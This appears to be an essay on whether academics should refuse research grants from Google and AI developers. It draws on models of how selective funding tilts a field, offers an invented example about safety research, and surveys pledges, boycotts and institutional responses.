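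Google said it had made more than 6,500 grants to outside researchers in 15 years and that Stark was the first person to turn one down. A count of rejected grants leaves out researchers who stop applying, such as Vijay Chidambaram, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin. He had received $30,000 from Google in 2018 but said he could no longer accept its money in good conscience.

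The sums were negligible for Google, and neither Gebru nor Mitchell returned. The company did outline changes to its rules for publishing research, but nearly 2,700 of its employees and more than 4,300 other people had already signed a protest, so it is impossible to tell how much the refusals contributed. Stark's decision also set back research. His project would have examined how companies were introducing AI that detects emotions, and the industry might not have welcomed the findings.

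Fortune (2017) reported that Daniel Crane, a law professor at the University of Michigan, declined Google's money for a paper arguing against antitrust regulation of search engines because he thought such money got in the way of objective research. The paper still supported Google's position, and was probably more persuasive because Google had not funded it.

In 2025 and 2026, no professor appears to have turned down a frontier developer's grant as publicly as Stark did, although some academics have attacked the grants. In December 2025 OpenAI offered up to $2 million for research on AI and mental health, in awards of $5,000 to $100,000. *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms* (Matias and Epps, 2025) argues that these sums are too small to produce reliable answers, noting that the median project grant from the National Institute of Mental Health was $642,918 in 2024. It also criticizes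 OpenAI for withholding the data that would help researchers most, its records of how people use its products.

OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) reports more than 1,000 applications. The budget would cover only 20 awards of the maximum size, so the company could easily have replaced a winner who withdrew.

### How a company can tilt a field without corrupting anyone

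A company that can choose among many willing researchers doesn't need to influence any of them. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) illustrates this with drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Around 1980, cardiologists disagreed about how to test the drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard looked at whether patients survived, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the irregular beats stopped, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look effective.

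Drug companies sought out researchers who used the quicker method. These researchers published many papers, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. Their method became standard even among cardiologists who had no industry funding. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

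Morganroth had recommended the same methods before he worked with the industry, so he could honestly say that its money had not changed his views. Winkle changed his mind after he identified a potentially deadly side effect, and the companies cancelled his contracts. If Morganroth had refused their money, the companies could have looked for another cardiologist who already agreed with him.

Holman and Bruner also built a computer model of 20 researchers who compare a drug with no treatment. Patients recover 50 per cent of the time without the drug and 45 per cent of the time with it. But the researchers measure recovery in slightly different ways, so some of them honestly find that the drug works better. A company pays for extra experiments by anyone whose method makes the drug look good enough. Sometimes a newcomer replaces a researcher, and is most likely to learn the methods of whoever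 runs the most experiments.

The simulated researchers cannot be bribed, because the money affects only how many experiments they run. Company funding still made the group less likely to settle on the right answer, and larger grants reduced the chance further. When everyone used the same method, the company had no basis for choosing among them, and its money had no such effect. The model shows that choosing whom to fund is enough to mislead a field, but not how often this happens. Some simulated groups also went wrong without company money, because their methods varied so much.

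Something similar may have happened in antitrust law. A reporter named Mullins told Texas Standard that Google monitored law schools' research, identified professors who wrote favourably about its practices, and offered them money to write more.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 100 honest researchers test a developer's models (all numbers here are invented). Fifty use methods that tend to make the models look safe, such as asking ordinary questions, and the other fifty use methods that tend to expose faults, such as trying to provoke dangerous answers. Each researcher publishes two papers a year, or four with the developer's money.

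Without funding, 100 of the 200 papers are favourable. If the developer funds 30 of the first fifty, those 30 publish 120 papers and the other 20 publish 40, so 160 of 260 papers, or about 62 per cent, are favourable. The table shows what happens as more of the first fifty refuse and the developer replaces them while it can.

| Number who refuse, out of 50 | Researchers with grants | Favourable papers | All papers | Favourable share |
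|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 30 | 160 | 260 | 62% |
| 30 | 20 | 140 | 240 | 58% |
| 40 | 10 | 120 | 220 | 55% |
| 50 | 0 | 100 | 200 | 50% |

If ten of the original 30 refuse, ten like-minded colleagues take their place and nothing changes. Forty of the 50 have to refuse before the share falls to 55 per cent. They are also the least likely to refuse, since their own research suggests that the developer's models are safe.

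A ban at one university has the same weakness. Suppose the university employs ten researchers from each group, and the developer funds six of them. After a ban, the favourable share of the university's own papers falls from 62 to 50 per cent. But the developer gives the six grants to researchers elsewhere, so the favourable share across the whole field stays at 62 per cent. The university also produces less of the field's output, about 15 per cent instead of 20. A ban could therefore protect the balance of research on one campus, but it would change the field only if so many other universities joined in that the developer ran short of willing researchers.

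Refusal can even make the imbalance worse. Suppose the developer awards its 30 grants by lottery, and 15 go to each group. Half of all papers are still favourable. If the 15 winners who look for faults then decline on principle, and nobody replaces them, the favourable share rises to 57 per cent, even though the developer didn't choose the winners. Critics therefore have a reason to accept grants from a developer that is willing to fund them.

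The effect can also grow over time. If the next generation learns its methods in proportion to the papers published, 62 of every 100 newcomers will use favourable methods, and another 30 grants will raise the favourable share to about 71 per cent. Public money does not necessarily help, because an agency that funded the 30 most productive researchers would pick the same people the developer had. In Holman and Bruner's simulations, a public funder that rewarded productivity made the group less reliable, while one that ignored work done with industry money made it more reliable.

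The example assumes that all papers are equally influential, but Gnewuch and Ruas found that leading AI conferences engage more with industry-funded research than with unfunded research. It also leaves open which methods are right. If the developer's models are safe, funding the first group might bring the literature closer to the truth. Holman and Bruner avoided this problem by stipulating that the drug was worse than no treatment, but nobody can stipulate whether a real AI model is safe.

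### Influence without any funding

A company can also mislead people with research it did not pay for, as Stanford's provost said of tobacco companies in 2007. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) simulates scientists who compare two options, one slightly better than the other. Policymakers hear from some of the scientists directly and also from a propagandist, who passes on only the genuine results that happen to favour the worse option. In many simulations, the policymakers became almost certain that the worse option was better, even though the scientists all reached the right answer.

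Refusing a grant does not stop a company from quoting research selectively, but larger studies can help. In the model, the propagandist did best when the question was hard, policymakers listened to few scientists, and the studies were small, because small studies produce more misleading results by chance. OpenAI's $2 million could pay for 100 mental health studies at $20,000 each, or for about three of the size that the National Institute of Mental Health typically funds. According to the model, the 100 small studies would give a company much more to quote selectively, even if every researcher was independent.

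### What the person who refuses gains

Some benefits of refusal do not depend on what other researchers do. Matias and Epps found in their own research that bereaved families who blame technology companies for a death will not talk to scientists who take those companies' money. A psychologist who refuses the money can therefore gather evidence that a funded colleague cannot, and would also be harder to discredit as an expert witness.

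A professor who publicly rules out taking a company's money also has no reason to write papers that could attract it. Mullins pointed out that professors who know Google pays for research may start writing such papers.

A field may need only a small number of such people, since a court can learn a lot from one credible expert, but they could become scarce. In July 2026 OpenAI announced free use of its most advanced models for 100,000 academics through 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). R&D World describes the offer as part of a $250 million programme. If most specialists accept such support, the few who decline it will be more useful to courts and regulators, even though they do not measurably change the balance of published research.

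### Who can afford to refuse

Stark acknowledged that many people could not have done what he did. His department had enough money without Google's award. Fewer American scientists are now in that position. The Wesleyan Argus' *Trump Administration Continues to Delay “DEI” Research Grants, STEM Professors Talk Impacts* (2026) reports a 13 per cent success rate for NIH applications. Alison O'Neil, an assistant professor of neuroscience at Wesleyan University whose grants were running out, told the paper that reviewers used to discuss the top half of proposals and now discuss only the top 30 per cent.

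Rich universities can reduce the loss when a researcher refuses a grant. Harvard Magazine's *When Government Funding Dropped, Harvard Found Partners* reports that new federal research funding at Harvard has fallen by about 20 per cent, and that the university has put $150 million of its own money into a research fund. Even Harvard's scientists are looking for more corporate support. A researcher at a college without such a fund would lose more by refusing the same grant.

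Refusal can also put researchers at a growing disadvantage over their careers. For its study of the 2020 US election, Meta worked with two academics who already had ties to the company and let them choose their own team, but only from people who had taken part in an earlier Meta project, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe. Anyone who had stayed out of that project on principle was therefore ineligible for the election study, which offered data that outsiders could not get. An AI developer that gave early access to its next model only to researchers it already knew would penalise refusal in the same way.

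Supervisors often decide whether to accept a developer's money before their doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers have any say. A student who objects to the grant must raise the matter with the person who will write their references. Paying the student from another source might not solve the problem. If the developer chose the laboratory for its methods, the student learns those methods whoever pays the salary, which is how they spread in Holman and Bruner's model. A supervisor's refusal can also harm students who have no objection to the company, because they may lose a paid position or the computing time needed to finish a thesis.

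The AAUP's *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions* (2025) recommends that faculty, staff and students be able to opt out of technology without added burden or harm to their working or learning conditions. In the survey behind it, 15 per cent of respondents said they had to use AI, and at least 95 per cent thought meaningful opt-out policies were important. Only about 500 of the 5,000 members invited replied, so people with strong views may be overrepresented.

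The recommendation concerns software, but a university could apply it to grants. It could let students move to another project at the same pay, cover their stipends while they look for one, and forbid supervisors to hold the request against them. This would cost much less than replacing the whole grant and would give students some of the freedom that defenders of individual choice claim for professors.

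### When a personal choice becomes a rule

The AAUP has also changed its position on collective refusal. In 2006 it accepted that academics, individually or in groups, could decline to cooperate with institutions they disagreed with, but it opposed systematic academic boycotts as a threat to the free exchange of ideas. The AAUP's *Statement on Academic Boycotts* (2024), which replaced that position, says that boycotts do not in themselves violate academic freedom and can be a legitimate response to conditions incompatible with the mission of higher education. It also says that faculty and students should decide for themselves whether to take part, and that neither universities nor governments should discipline them for joining, declining to join or criticising a boycott.

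The statement allows boycotts only of higher education institutions that violate academic freedom or the fundamental rights it depends on, so it neither endorses nor forbids a boycott of OpenAI. But its protection for individuals would easily extend to funding from AI developers. A university that followed it would not punish a professor for refusing a developer's grant, or for accepting one while colleagues organised a boycott.

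A pledge fits this principle as long as it binds only the people who sign it. *An open letter from educators who refuse the call to adopt GenAI*, dated 6 July 2025, commits its signatories to keep generative AI out of their own educational work. Like many such letters, it also makes demands of institutions. Guest's *Open Letter*, from academics in the Netherlands, asks for scholarly discussion free of the conflicts of interest caused by industry funding, and for "reasoned resistance" to "always be an option". The second request leaves every academic free to choose, but a university that enforced the first could keep colleagues with industry grants out of the discussion.

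In March 2026, Times Higher Education's *Edinburgh staff urge university to ditch OpenAI deal* reported that more than 350 people had signed a letter calling on the University of Edinburgh to end its partnership with OpenAI. Signing was voluntary, but ending the partnership would also take the service away from colleagues who had not signed.

Pressure can make a pledge compulsory without a vote. Suppose a head of department circulates a pledge to refuse AI developers' money and publishes the signatories' names. A lecturer due for promotion might sign without agreeing. The AAUP's statement rules out formal reprisals but lets colleagues criticise one another's choices, so it offers the lecturer little protection against disapproval. The department could offer more protection by keeping the list private and out of promotion files.

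A binding vote is an institutional ban, even if its supporters call it something else. But a group can refuse funding for itself without restricting anyone's research. For example, in March 2021 a leading conference on fairness in computing, which Gebru had helped to found, suspended Google's sponsorship, but everyone who attended could still apply to Google for a grant.

A unit's refusal can also be hard to interpret. ProPublica reported that a Stanford research centre had promised not to use Google's money for privacy research. Two years earlier, one of the centre's researchers had helped to uncover privacy violations that led to a $22.5 million fine for Google. The promise could be a sensible way to keep a sponsor out of research in which it has a stake, but some academics called it problematic. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at the University of Maryland, said such a condition was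 unusual and showed that the subject was very sensitive. Stanford and Google both said the promise had nothing to do with the earlier research. A centre that makes such a promise would be more convincing if it also found other money for the subject.

Mathematicians have proposed a collective approach that does not require refusal. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, asks that collaborations with industry meet the same standards as other academic research. Leiden University (2026) explains that individual researchers may be in a weak position against powerful technology companies, so institutions should support them with legal advice and codes of conduct. A mathematician who dislikes a clause in a developer's agreement can usually only accept it or reject the agreement. A group of universities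 could ask the developer to remove the clause, and removing it would also protect researchers who would have signed without reading it.
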